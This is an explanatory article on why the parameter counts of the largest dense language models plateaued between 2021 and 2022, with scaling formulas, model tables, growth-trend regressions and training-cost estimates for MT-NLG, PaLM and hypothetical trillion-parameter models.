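# Why the largest language models stopped growing between 2021 and 2022

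## What a parameter count measures, and how fast it grew before 2021

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its size is usually measured in parameters, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. Between 2018 and 2020, the parameter count of the largest models grew about 1,500-fold. In October 2021 Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, and six months later Google's PaLM had 540 billion. Nobody then published a larger model of the same kind before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The proposed explanations for this pause are the cost of training, the limits of the hardware, a revision of the theory that had favoured large models, and the cost of running them for users.

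### Counting parameters

Training starts from random parameter values. The network predicts what comes next in a text, and an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After many repetitions the developers stop, and the final parameters are the model.

The network reads tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) turned 16.2 billion words of web text into 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Their vocabulary, the full list of tokens a model can read or write, had 50,257 entries.

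Nearly all the large language models of these years are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part lets a token draw on the tokens before it, and it holds four square grids of parameters, each width × width. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. It expands the list to four times its length and shrinks it again, which takes two grids of 4 × width² parameters each. Four plus eight makes twelve, so

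parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lists the model as having 96 layers and a width of 12,288. With these values, the formula gives 173.9 billion parameters. It leaves out the table that translates tokens and their positions into lists of numbers. The table adds about 0.6 billion, and the sum matches the 174.6 billion in the paper's appendix, which is usually rounded to 175 billion.

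A model's parameter count grows with the square of its width but only in direct proportion to its number of layers. GPT-3 has twice as many layers as its predecessor GPT-2 but is 7.7 times as wide, which makes it over 100 times larger. At a given parameter count, the ratio of width to depth has little effect on how well a model predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues compared a wide 6-layer network with the 48-layer GPT-2 at a similar parameter count, and the two models' prediction errors differed by less than 3%. This is much of the reason a model's design could be summarized by its parameter count.

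### Dense and sparse models

Comparing models by parameter count is fair only if they use their parameters in the same way. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts, a type of sparse model, sends each token through only some of them.

Suppose a hypothetical model has 2 billion parameters that every token passes through, plus eight "experts" of 1 billion parameters each. A small router picks one expert for each token. The model has 10 billion total parameters, but only 3 billion active parameters, which are the ones it uses for a given token. A dense model with 10 billion parameters uses all of them for every token, so it does more than three times as much arithmetic per token.

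In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus and Zoph, 2021) described sparse models at Google with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times GPT-3's count. A chart that combines sparse models with dense ones like GPT-3 therefore shows a jump in 2021 instead of a pause. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) claimed the size record for its model only among "monolithic" (dense) models, and said it was unclear whether a sparse model gets as much out of each parameter.

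### From parameters to training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a training run takes. For a dense model a short formula gives it to a good approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. To make its prediction, the network multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. To learn from the error, it then works backwards through the layers, calculating how the error depends on each parameter and on the values that each layer received from the layer below. It needs the second result to continue downwards. JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives from the rules of matrix multiplication that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations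 as the prediction, which brings the total to six.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying six by the model's 174.6 billion parameters and by the 300 billion tokens gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the figure that Brown and colleagues report. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need ten years to do this much computation. The formula leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with one another, but for a model of GPT-3's dimensions these add less than 2%.

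Two models can therefore differ greatly in size and take about the same amount of compute to train. The GPT-3 paper gives an example. RoBERTa-Large, from 2019, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 2,000 billion tokens. One of the smaller versions of GPT-3 has 2.65 billion parameters, more than seven times as many, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Their training compute differs by about 12%, so training compute can keep growing even when parameter counts do not.

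### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

The largest dense language models of 2018 to 2020 followed each other quickly:

| Model | Developer | Published | Parameters | Multiple of the model before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4.4 |
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 |
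| T5 | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | 1.3 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | 1.5 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10 |

From the first row to the last, the count doubled every 2.2 months on average, but growth was rather uneven. Between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG, a year apart, the doubling time was about three and a half months, and the last two increases before GPT-3 were small. OpenAI then multiplied the record by ten in three months with GPT-3. With so few points, a fitted growth rate depends a good deal on whether GPT-3 is included.

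Longer data series show the same acceleration, though less sharply. Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021), which drew on 139 systems built since 1952, found that language models doubled in size about every 18 months until sometime between 2016 and 2018, and every 4 to 8 months afterwards. The article also gives an estimate by eye of 3 to 5 months for the later period, so that doubling time is imprecise. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, found seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of growth between 1950 and 2018 and five more in the next four years. The growth from GPT-1 to GPT-3 accounts for a little over three of those five.

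### Why forecasters watched the number

Parameter counts were a convenient measure because developers usually published them, or enough about the design for others to work them out. Epoch AI gave this as one reason for using them, along with their value as a rough proxy for a model's complexity, but said that training compute and the amount of data were arguably better indicators. It also acknowledged a bias towards large models that developers had built to find out how large a model could be.

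The more important reason was that size seemed to predict performance. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their loss, a score for prediction error that falls as a model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss fell smoothly as models grew, by 5% with each doubling of the parameters, as long as data and training time did not run short. This trend showed no sign of weakening in the largest models. The paper also advised developers to put most of any additional compute into a larger model and only a little into more data. According to the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, this conclusion led to models such as GPT-3.

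Doubling a model's size lowers the loss by 5% on this curve, and even a tenfold increase lowers it by only about 16%. In early 2020, researchers disagreed about whether such gains were worth having. The dispute centred on LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage. Turing-NLG had twice the parameters of Megatron-LM and scored 1.5% better, and some researchers concluded that more hardware and more data were not the way forward. Brown and colleagues cite that conclusion and disagree with it. Their model, GPT-3, scored 76% on the test, against a previous best of 68%, and 86% when the prompt included a few solved examples.

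GPT-3 impressed people because it could pick up a task from a handful of solved examples in its prompt, with no further training. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that this ability was mostly absent in GPT-2. The two models had nearly the same design, so scale was the natural explanation, though it was easy to forget that GPT-3 had more training text as well as more parameters. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, records that several participants expected the trend to hold for much larger models.

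### What people expected next

NVIDIA, which sold the chips used to train these models, made the boldest public forecast of their growth. In a keynote on 12 April 2021, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that model sizes were doubling every two and a half months, according to Rev's transcript. He expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022 and more than 100 trillion by 2023. NVIDIA put the 2023 figure at the top of a slide, above a chart that ran from a 2018 model with 94 million parameters to GPT-3.

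Huang's rate of one doubling every two and a half months was high even by his own numbers. He had just told the audience that models had grown from 65 million parameters to 175 billion in three years, or one doubling every 3.2 months. But his target of 100 trillion parameters, a little over nine doublings above GPT-3, did not require so fast a rate. At Huang's rate, the largest model would have reached the target in spring 2022. At Epoch AI's 4 months per doubling, it would have taken until mid-2023, and at 8 months until mid-2026. The forecast was therefore a fair reading of the chart if one used the faster estimates and assumed that nothing would slow growth.

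The same speech contained a reason for doubt. Huang said that a model with one trillion parameters would need three to four months on Selene, NVIDIA's own supercomputer and by his account the fifth fastest in the world. By C ≈ 6ND, a model with 100 trillion parameters and the same number of training tokens needs a hundred times as much compute, which would take Selene 25 to 33 years. Huang took the figure for one trillion as a sign of demand for the clusters that NVIDIA sells: "lots of DGX SuperPODs will be needed around the world".

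In August 2021 another hardware seller, Cerebras (2021), announced that a single one of its machines could support a model of 120 trillion parameters, though nobody had trained such a model. It called this "brain-scale" because the human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Andrew Feldman, the company's chief executive, said in *Wired*'s *A New Chip Cluster Will Make Massive AI Models Possible*: "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years, but this was repeated less often. By the end of the year *Trillions of Parameters*, a review of 2021 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, had repeated the rumour of a 100-trillion-parameter successor to GPT-3 and saw "no end in sight". The headline of Analytics India Magazine's *We Might See A 100T Language Model In 2022* raised the possibility of a model that size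 as early as the following year.

That last article also contains the best evidence against its headline. It reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an online meetup that GPT-4 would be no bigger than GPT-3 but would use more compute. Altman was in a position to know his company's plans, unlike Huang and Feldman. If he meant a dense model, then C ≈ 6ND implies that the additional compute would be used to train on more tokens.

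## What the record shows between GPT-3 and GPT-4

Huang had expected models with several trillion parameters by 2022. The largest dense model published that year, Google's PaLM, had 540 billion, only 2% more than the record set in October 2021. Whether this was a pause depends on which models one counts and how fast one thinks they should have grown.

### The large models in order

The table lists the main large language models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 by month of publication. The last column shows what access outsiders had at publication or soon afterwards. The table omits a few models, such as Google's LaMDA and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but none of them was larger than the largest dense model published by then.

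| Published | Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Type | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | Dense | Public, through an API |
| January 2021 | Switch | Google | 1,600 | Sparse | Research only |
| April 2021 | PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 | Dense | Research only |
| May 2021 | HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | Dense | Naver's own services |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0 | Beijing Academy of AI | 1,750 | Sparse | Research only |
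| August 2021 | Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | Dense | Public, through an API |
| October 2021 | Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | Dense | On application |
| October 2021 | MT-NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 | Dense | Research only |
| December 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | Dense | Research only |
| December 2021 | GLaM | Google | 1,200 | Sparse | Research only |
| April 2022 | PaLM | Google | 540 | Dense | Research only |
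| May 2022 | OPT-175B | Meta | 175 | Dense | Download for researchers, on request |
| July 2022 | BLOOM | BigScience | 176 | Dense | Public download |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Public, through ChatGPT and an API |

Eight of the ten dense models have between 175 and 280 billion parameters. The two exceptions, MT-NLG and PaLM, are almost the same size. The record size for a dense model rose from 175 to 204 billion parameters in the year after GPT-3, then more than doubled in October 2021 with MT-NLG. It had tripled in about 17 months, but grew by only 2% over the next 17 months, between MT-NLG and GPT-4.

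In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Microsoft and NVIDIA claimed that MT-NLG had three times as many parameters as the largest existing model of its type. That is correct if the comparison is with GPT-3 or Jurassic-1, and by that comparison GPT-3's record stood almost unchanged for about 16 months. If Chinese and Korean models are included, PanGu-α took the record from GPT-3 after eleven months, with 14% more parameters.

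Sparse models had passed one trillion parameters well before MT-NLG appeared, but their totals are not directly comparable with those of dense models. The three sparse models in the table also show almost no growth, although Alibaba's M6-10T reached ten trillion parameters in October 2021.

Between October 2021 and April 2022, the largest developers kept using more compute to train each new model, but the extra compute no longer went into parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA trained MT-NLG on 270 billion tokens, which by C ≈ 6ND took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, 2.7 times as much as GPT-3. Google trained PaLM, a model of nearly the same size as MT-NLG, on 780 billion tokens. That took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times as much as MT-NLG.

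### What counts as deployed

The answer is different for the largest *deployed* model, because most of the models in the table had no outside users in this period. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from closed to fully open. Nobody outside the developer can use any part of a closed system, and the paper lists DeepMind's Gopher as an example. In a staged release, the developer opens the system step by step. With hosted access, people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers. The next level is an API, which lets other people's software send text to the model and receive its answers, and GPT-3 was available this way. OPT-175B was downloadable. BLOOM was fully open, so BigScience also published the training data and the other components.

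MT-NLG and PaLM, the two largest dense models, were closed or nearly closed to outside users. Microsoft and NVIDIA called MT-NLG a "research collaboration", and their announcement offered no way to use it, though it mentioned precautions for "any use of MT-NLG in production scenarios". Google kept PaLM closed to the public for most of a year.

A model counts as deployed here once outsiders can send it text and get an answer. The largest deployed dense model had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and 178 billion in 2021, or 245 billion including Yuan 1.0, which users had to apply for. No developer announced a larger deployed dense model before GPT-4. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) records that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI did not disclose the size of the model behind it. By this measure, the pause began with GPT-3 in 2020, more than a year earlier than it did for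 published models, and lasted almost three years.

The size of the largest model anyone has trained is evidence of what was feasible and what developers thought worth trying. The size of the largest model in public use also depends on the cost of running it. Most of the forecasts from 2021 were about the largest model trained, so published dense models are the fairer test of them.

### Growth rates across 238 systems

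Thirteen models are too few for a reliable growth rate. Villalobos and colleagues used a sample of 238 machine learning systems published between the 1950s and 2022. Each had more than 1,000 citations, recognized historical importance, a record benchmark result, or use in an important product. The sample covers language, vision, games and other tasks, and includes only the largest model from each paper.

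For each period they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of model size against the date. The slope of the line is the growth rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year. R² is the share of the variation in size that the date accounts for, ranging from 0 if the date does not help predict size to 1 if every system lies on the line.

| Systems | Number | Slope (OOM a year) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
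| 1952 to 2018 | 109 | 0.1 | 0.62 |
| 2018 to 2022, all | 129 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| 2018 to 2022, below 20 billion parameters | 102 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2018 to 2022, above 70 billion parameters | 27 | 0 | 0.00 |

A slope of 0.9 means model sizes grew about eightfold a year. But when Villalobos and colleagues split the recent systems by size, the smaller ones grew only about threefold a year and the large ones did not grow at all. Much of the overall slope therefore comes from a group of very large models that arrived in 2020.

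The paper and its web summary give different growth figures for the large models. The paper gives a slope of 0, followed by the values −0.4, −0.1 and 0.2 in brackets. The summary, which Villalobos and colleagues put online on 5 July 2022, gives a slope of −0.1, the middle value in the brackets. The paper's doubling time is 209 months, which would mean that large models doubled in size every 17 years, while the summary's is −14.2 months, which would mean that they halved every 14 months. Neither doubling time is reliable, because doubling time is proportional to one divided by the slope, and when the slope is close to zero a tiny change in it can turn a very slow doubling into a halving. Both versions are best read as showing no trend.

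That flat line should be read with some caution, partly because the 27 systems include recommendation systems and early sparse models as well as dense language models. Among the language models alone, sizes appear to fall, which Villalobos and colleagues attribute to two large sparse models from Google, GShard and Switch. Without those two, the trend for language models is flat.

The cut-off at 70 billion also flattens the line by itself, because it admits only exceptional models from mid-2020 but fairly ordinary large models from 2022. The sample therefore shows less growth than there was. Villalobos and colleagues chose the split after looking at the chart, and they warn that dividing such a small sample risks overfitting, which means finding a pattern in noise.

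Finally, the regression describes the typical large model, not the largest. The record for model size tripled during the same period, but most developers who followed OpenAI built models close to GPT-3's size, which kept the average down.

### The empty range below the large models

The split reflects a gap in model sizes. After 2020, developers published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and about a dozen with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. Derek Jones first noticed this parameter gap, and Villalobos and colleagues tested whether it could be due to chance.

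Villalobos and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of model size rises in a straight line over time, with random scatter around the line that follows a bell curve. They fitted this model to the real data, simulated 238 systems with the same dates as the real ones, and measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten systems. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times. The simulated gaps were nearly always narrower than the real one, and they put the probability of a gap this wide on the order of one in 100,000.

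The figure of one in 100,000 is more precise than the method allows. An event that unlikely will usually not occur in 10,000 runs, so the estimate must rest on some extrapolation from the simulated gaps. It also covers all types of system, although the gap is mostly in language models. For the 71 language models alone the probability is 0.02, and for the "other" category, which includes recommendation systems, it is 0.23. The language-model result is decent evidence that something other than chance was at work, but much weaker evidence than a probability of one in 100,000 would be.

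Some models fell within the range. Anthropic had one with 52 billion parameters, but it did not meet the criteria for inclusion, and the rule of one model per paper excluded the smaller versions of PaLM (62 billion) and HyperCLOVA (39 billion). The gap also narrowed, from a full order of magnitude when GPT-3 appeared to 0.54 orders of magnitude by 2022, after DeepMind's Chinchilla lowered its upper edge to 70 billion parameters and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B raised its lower edge to 20 billion.

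The gap matters to the question of the pause because it suggests that the large models were a separate group that began with GPT-3. Among the possible causes, Villalobos and colleagues find most support for the idea that anyone who wanted to beat GPT-3 had to start near its size, though they are not confident that this explains the whole gap. If so, the slope of 0.9 OOM a year includes one very large jump in 2020, and extending it into 2022 assumes that somebody would make another jump like it.

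### How far the record fell short

With that caveat, the trend can be extended from MT-NLG, which had 530 billion parameters in October 2021. Growth of 0.9 OOM in a year multiplies this by 10^0.9, or 7.9, which gives 4.2 trillion in October 2022. The largest published dense model at that time was still PaLM, with 540 billion, just over an eighth of that number.

The rate of 0.9 OOM a year may be the wrong one to use, because it comes from notable systems of every kind, not from the largest dense language models. The next table therefore repeats the calculation with two slower rates. Systems below 20 billion parameters grew by 0.5 OOM a year. The record size for dense models grew by 0.34 OOM a year between GPT-3 and MT-NLG, when some people already thought that growth had slowed.

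| Growth rate (OOM a year) | Expected in October 2022 | Expected in March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 0.5 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion |
| 0.34 | 1.2 trillion | 1.6 trillion |

If dense models had kept growing at even the slowest of the three rates, one with more than a trillion parameters, over twice the size of PaLM, would have appeared by October 2022. The largest dense models fell short of all three trends, though the size of the shortfall depends heavily on which trend is used.

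The expectation of fast growth also continued after the growth had stopped. In January 2023, Patel wrote in *The AI Brick Wall* that modern AI had been built on increasing parameters, tokens and general complexity by an order of magnitude every year. In the same article, he named PaLM, then nine months old, as the most advanced dense model that anyone had trained and publicly described.

### Was GPT-3 the anomaly?

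Perhaps growth never slowed, and GPT-3 was just ahead of the trend. Readers were already debating this in an online discussion of the MT-NLG announcement in October 2021. One saw a noticeable slowdown compared with the trend line through earlier models. Another replied that GPT-3 was the largest jump on the chart and that MT-NLG fitted a line through only the models before GPT-3. This reader added that the pandemic had probably delayed some projects. A third answered that even the pre-GPT-3 line was steeper than the growth that followed, and that MT-NLG would be the biggest shortfall so far. Others took the announcement as a sign that scaling was continuing.

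The evidence partly supports both sides. The last record before GPT-3 was Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters in February 2020. If the record had grown from there at 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, it would have reached about 190 billion in April 2021, when PanGu-α had 200 billion, and 540 billion in October 2021, when MT-NLG had 530 billion. By this measure, GPT-3 came about ten months ahead of the trend, the rest of the field caught up in spring 2021, and MT-NLG was almost exactly on trend.

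The record models before GPT-3 had grown faster than that. From GPT-1 to Turing-NLG, the parameter count rose by 1.3 OOM a year. At this rate it would have reached 2.5 trillion by October 2021, nearly five times the size of MT-NLG. This is the steeper line the third reader had in mind. It rests on a handful of models over 20 months, but Villalobos and colleagues fitted the gentler line to data that run into 2022, so that line already includes any slowdown in 2021.

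In October 2021 the evidence could not settle which of the two was right. Six months later the choice mattered less, because the gentler line had risen to 1.5 trillion parameters and PaLM was barely larger than MT-NLG. GPT-3's early arrival can explain why the largest models grew so little in the year after it, but not why they grew so little after MT-NLG, when the gentler line had caught up with their actual size.

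### A short period and few developers

Records in model size are rare, and 17 months is not a long gap between them. PaLM and GPT-4 were eleven months apart, as were GPT-3 and PanGu-α. Large jumps are rarer still. Villalobos and colleagues count only about four language models in their whole dataset that were ten times larger than any before them, and only two of these, Word2Vec and GPT-3, came after 2010.

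Before GPT-4, only two projects had published a dense model with more than 300 billion parameters, one by Microsoft and NVIDIA and the other by Google. If either had trained a model three times as large, there would be little sign that growth had stopped. Because the trend depends on two or three decisions, it could have flattened for reasons particular to the companies that made them.

By January 2023, Patel knew from investment research of 21 startups and 11 large corporations training models that should in theory match or exceed GPT-3 in quality. Many more organizations were working at that level than in 2020, but none of them had announced a dense model larger than PaLM. They seem more likely to have had a common reason for stopping there than to have all done so by chance.

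### The delay between training and publication

Developers often hold back finished models, so publication dates can mislead. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher in December 2021, but according to an appendix on its energy use, DeepMind had trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020. The record for dense models had therefore already reached 280 billion parameters at the end of 2020, months before PanGu-α appeared. Gopher looks like a step down from MT-NLG in the table because it was published later, although it is the older model.

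GPT-4 also came out well after it was trained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* dates the end of training to August 2022, seven months before the release. The gap after PaLM's publication is eleven months if measured to GPT-4's release but four if measured to the end of its training, so it is quite possible that nobody at OpenAI experienced 2022 as a pause.

If every developer waited nine months, though, every point on the chart would move nine months to the right and the slope would stay the same. Delays would create an apparent pause only if they got longer, and there is no sign of that in these two cases, since the delay was about a year for Gopher and seven months for GPT-4. For MT-NLG it was at most about eight months, because the training data include a web crawl from January 2021. A larger dense model from early 2022 with a delay like Gopher's should have become public by early 2023, and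 none did.

The remaining possibility is that somebody trained a larger dense model and never announced it. Solaiman's most closed category includes systems known only to a small group at the developer, so the public record cannot rule this out. It does not seem very likely for 2021 and 2022, however. The case studies in *Publication decisions for large language models* suggest that researchers at leading laboratories still had a strong incentive to publish model details, and companies liked to advertise size records.

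This openness did not extend to GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware and training compute. GPT-4 became the new leading model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but the release did not establish whether it had set a new size record for dense models.

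## The cost of training a larger model, and the incentive to build one

A dense model with a trillion parameters, about twice the size of MT-NLG or PaLM, would have been cheap for a large technology company to train on the amount of text usual at the time. Cost is therefore a weaker explanation for the pause than it first appears, even though larger models need more computation and the largest training runs already used thousands of expensive chips by 2021.

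### From parameters to dollars

The formula C ≈ 6ND gives the number of operations in a training run. Converting that into a price requires three more numbers: the chip's peak speed in operations per second, the utilization (the share of that speed the run achieves), and the hourly price of a chip.

cost ≈ 6ND ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

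NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020, was a common chip for training large models. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) lists its peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second. Patel put utilization at 40% to 60% of peak speed, rising with the size of the model, and reported that Google achieved 46% with PaLM. His firm, SemiAnalysis, surveyed startups and larger companies and arrived at a baseline price of about $1.50 per A100-hour in January 2023.

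At 50% utilization, an A100 performs 156 trillion operations per second, or 5.6 × 10¹⁷ per hour. MT-NLG took 8.6 × 10²³ operations to train, or 1.5 million chip-hours, which cost $2.3 million at $1.50 each. The table repeats this calculation for PaLM and three hypothetical dense models.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | A100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 million | $2.3 million |
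| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 million | $6.8 million |
| Hypothetical | 1 trillion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 million | $4.8 million |
| Hypothetical | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 214 million | $320 million |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 21 billion | $32 billion |

Training the first trillion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens would have cost about 30% less than training PaLM. That number of tokens was usual at the time, and GPT-3 and MT-NLG were trained on about as many. Google could have used PaLM's compute to train a 1.4-trillion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. Even a model with 4.2 trillion parameters, the size projected for October 2022 from the fastest growth trend, would have cost only about $20 million to train this way.

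The last two rows use 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended in a revised scaling law from March 2022. At a fixed ratio, a model ten times as large also needs ten times as many tokens, so it costs a hundred times as much to train. The rows reproduce the estimates in Patel's article of about $300 million for one trillion parameters and about $30 billion for ten trillion. He thought the one-trillion-parameter model was feasible for the largest technology companies. Training it would take 100,000 A100s about three months, and the cluster would cost a few billion dollars. The ten-trillion-parameter model would occupy a million A100s for more than two years, and finishing it in three months would require servers worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Patel placed the practical limit for dense models between these two sizes.

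The cost of training a trillion-parameter model therefore depends almost entirely on the number of tokens, and ranges from $5 million to $320 million. Rental cost could hold back a company that had adopted the new ratio, but MT-NLG appeared five months before that ratio was published, and during those months a model twice its size was easily affordable.

### Higher prices, experiments and staff

The $4.8 million is too low as a budget, partly because $1.50 an hour is a 2023 price and chips were more expensive in 2021. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives Google's cloud price for an A100 as $2.94 an hour, which raises the cost of the trillion-parameter model to $9.4 million. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) uses Amazon's prices, which are $4.10 an hour at the full rate and $1.45 with a three-year commitment.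 At the full rate, the model costs $13 million.

There was also a chip shortage. Excess demand had pushed the price of graphics chips to two or three times retail, according to Lohn and Musser, though they found that Amazon's rental prices for such chips had not changed since at least 2017. A shortage can stop even a project that has the money, but only about 370 A100s running for a year would supply 3.2 million chip-hours, and NVIDIA and Google already owned far more chips than that.

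Patel's figures also leave out staff, data preparation and recovery from failures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all the computation behind a model, including experiments and failed attempts, is between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The evidence is thin but fairly consistent. OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 alone added 14% to the compute of the main run, and Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B at roughly twice that of its largest run. Pay for researchers and engineers, including their shares in the company, makes up 29% to 49% of the cost of the whole project.

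These corrections multiply. Starting from $9.4 million, the median factor for experiments and the lowest share for staff give a total of $29 million, while the highest value of each gives $74 million. The higher total is fifteen times the original figure and would be prohibitive for a startup, but OpenAI could evidently afford that much. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for developing GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training during the pause, cost $90 million, excluding salaries.

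Renting also hides the cost of building the cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million, counting only energy and the value the chips lost during the run. They put the purchase price of the same hardware at $800 million. A newcomer would have had to raise a similar sum or find a cloud company with a large enough cluster. The companies that built MT-NLG and PaLM had their own clusters.

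### Comparison with published estimates and actual bills

Two sets of published cost estimates cover these models. Epoch AI uses the ownership method just described, while Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) multiplies chip-hours by cloud rental prices. The first column of figures below comes from the formula above, using Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.

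| Model | At $1.50 per A100-hour | Epoch AI (hardware depreciation and energy) | Stanford HAI (cloud rental) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $0.8 million | $2 million | $4.3 million |
| MT-NLG | $2.3 million | $4 million | $6.4 million |
| PaLM | $6.8 million | $3 million | $12.4 million |
| GPT-4 | $56 million | $40 million | $78 million |

The formula is least accurate for GPT-3, partly because OpenAI used the A100's predecessor, the V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. For MT-NLG, the published figures are two to three times higher than the formula's. None of these figures is evidence that a training run in 2021 strained Microsoft's or Google's budget.

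PaLM is the only model of the four that Google trained on its own chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that each TPU cost Google about $5,000 to produce, while a GPU that performed as well as the version used for PaLM would have sold for about $12,000. Google may therefore have paid less for PaLM than Microsoft and NVIDIA did for MT-NLG, although PaLM took three times the compute. However, Cottier and colleagues say their estimates for TPU-trained models are accurate only to within a factor of five.

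Evidence of actual training costs is rare, but it exists for two models of GPT-3's size. BLOOM took 1.16 million A100-hours at 48% utilization, which would cost $1.7 million at the formula's price of $1.50 an hour. Cottier and colleagues infer a real cost of about $1.2 million from the project's grant and the share of its energy used by the final run. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B records $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, a total of $2 million. Meta used 992 A100s, so the formula's price gives $1.2 million. That price is too high for BLOOM and too low for OPT-175B, but not by enough to matter here.

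Lohn and Musser put the cost of training the hypothetical trillion-parameter model at $19.2 million, four times the figure in the first table, because of two differences. They used NVIDIA's projection that such a model would need 42,000 petaFLOPS-days, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is twice as many as the table assumes. They also priced these operations on an older version of Google's TPU, which at full speed delivered about half as many operations per dollar as an A100 at Patel's price and 50% utilization.

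Lohn later estimated the cost at about $25 million under the old training practices and $650 million under the new ratio of tokens to parameters. The second figure seems to be wrong, because the inputs in his footnote give nearly $890 million at Amazon's full price and about $310 million with the three-year discount, which is close to Patel's estimate.

Lohn and Musser nevertheless argued that rising costs would end the growth in compute. From 2012 to 2018, the compute behind the largest AI systems had doubled every 3.4 months. If this had continued, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have used over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million, and by 2026 the largest would have cost more than the entire output of the US economy. But MT-NLG used about 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, about 1% of the projected amount, so growth had slowed long before costs reached the sums that made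 their argument compelling. They themselves described $450 million as "not unobtainable", and they thought that managing the traffic between thousands of chips was arguably the main obstacle to larger models.

Cost explains why the boldest forecasts failed. Lohn and Musser estimated that training a model with 100 trillion parameters, the size Huang had predicted for 2023, would require 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion. They assumed near-optimal efficiency, so a real attempt would probably have cost more. The lack of a model with one trillion parameters needs another explanation, and one possibility is that nobody had a good enough reason to build one.

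### What it took to beat GPT-3

Villalobos and colleagues proposed the record-setting hypothesis to explain the gap in model sizes between 20 and 70 billion parameters. After GPT-3, a team that wanted the best results in generating text had to build a larger model or find a new method, so it had little reason to train one of intermediate size. Teams with less money worked on other problems, for which a small model was enough.

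Their list of models fits this fairly well. Of the 13 models above the gap that followed GPT-3, nine were notable for a record in language generation, in English, Chinese or Korean. Of the 15 models below it, only Turing-NLG, which is older than GPT-3, had such a record. The other 14 were notable for things like speech recognition, new algorithms, or being the work of a volunteer collective. Villalobos and colleagues warn that they judged notability quickly, from the papers' abstracts.

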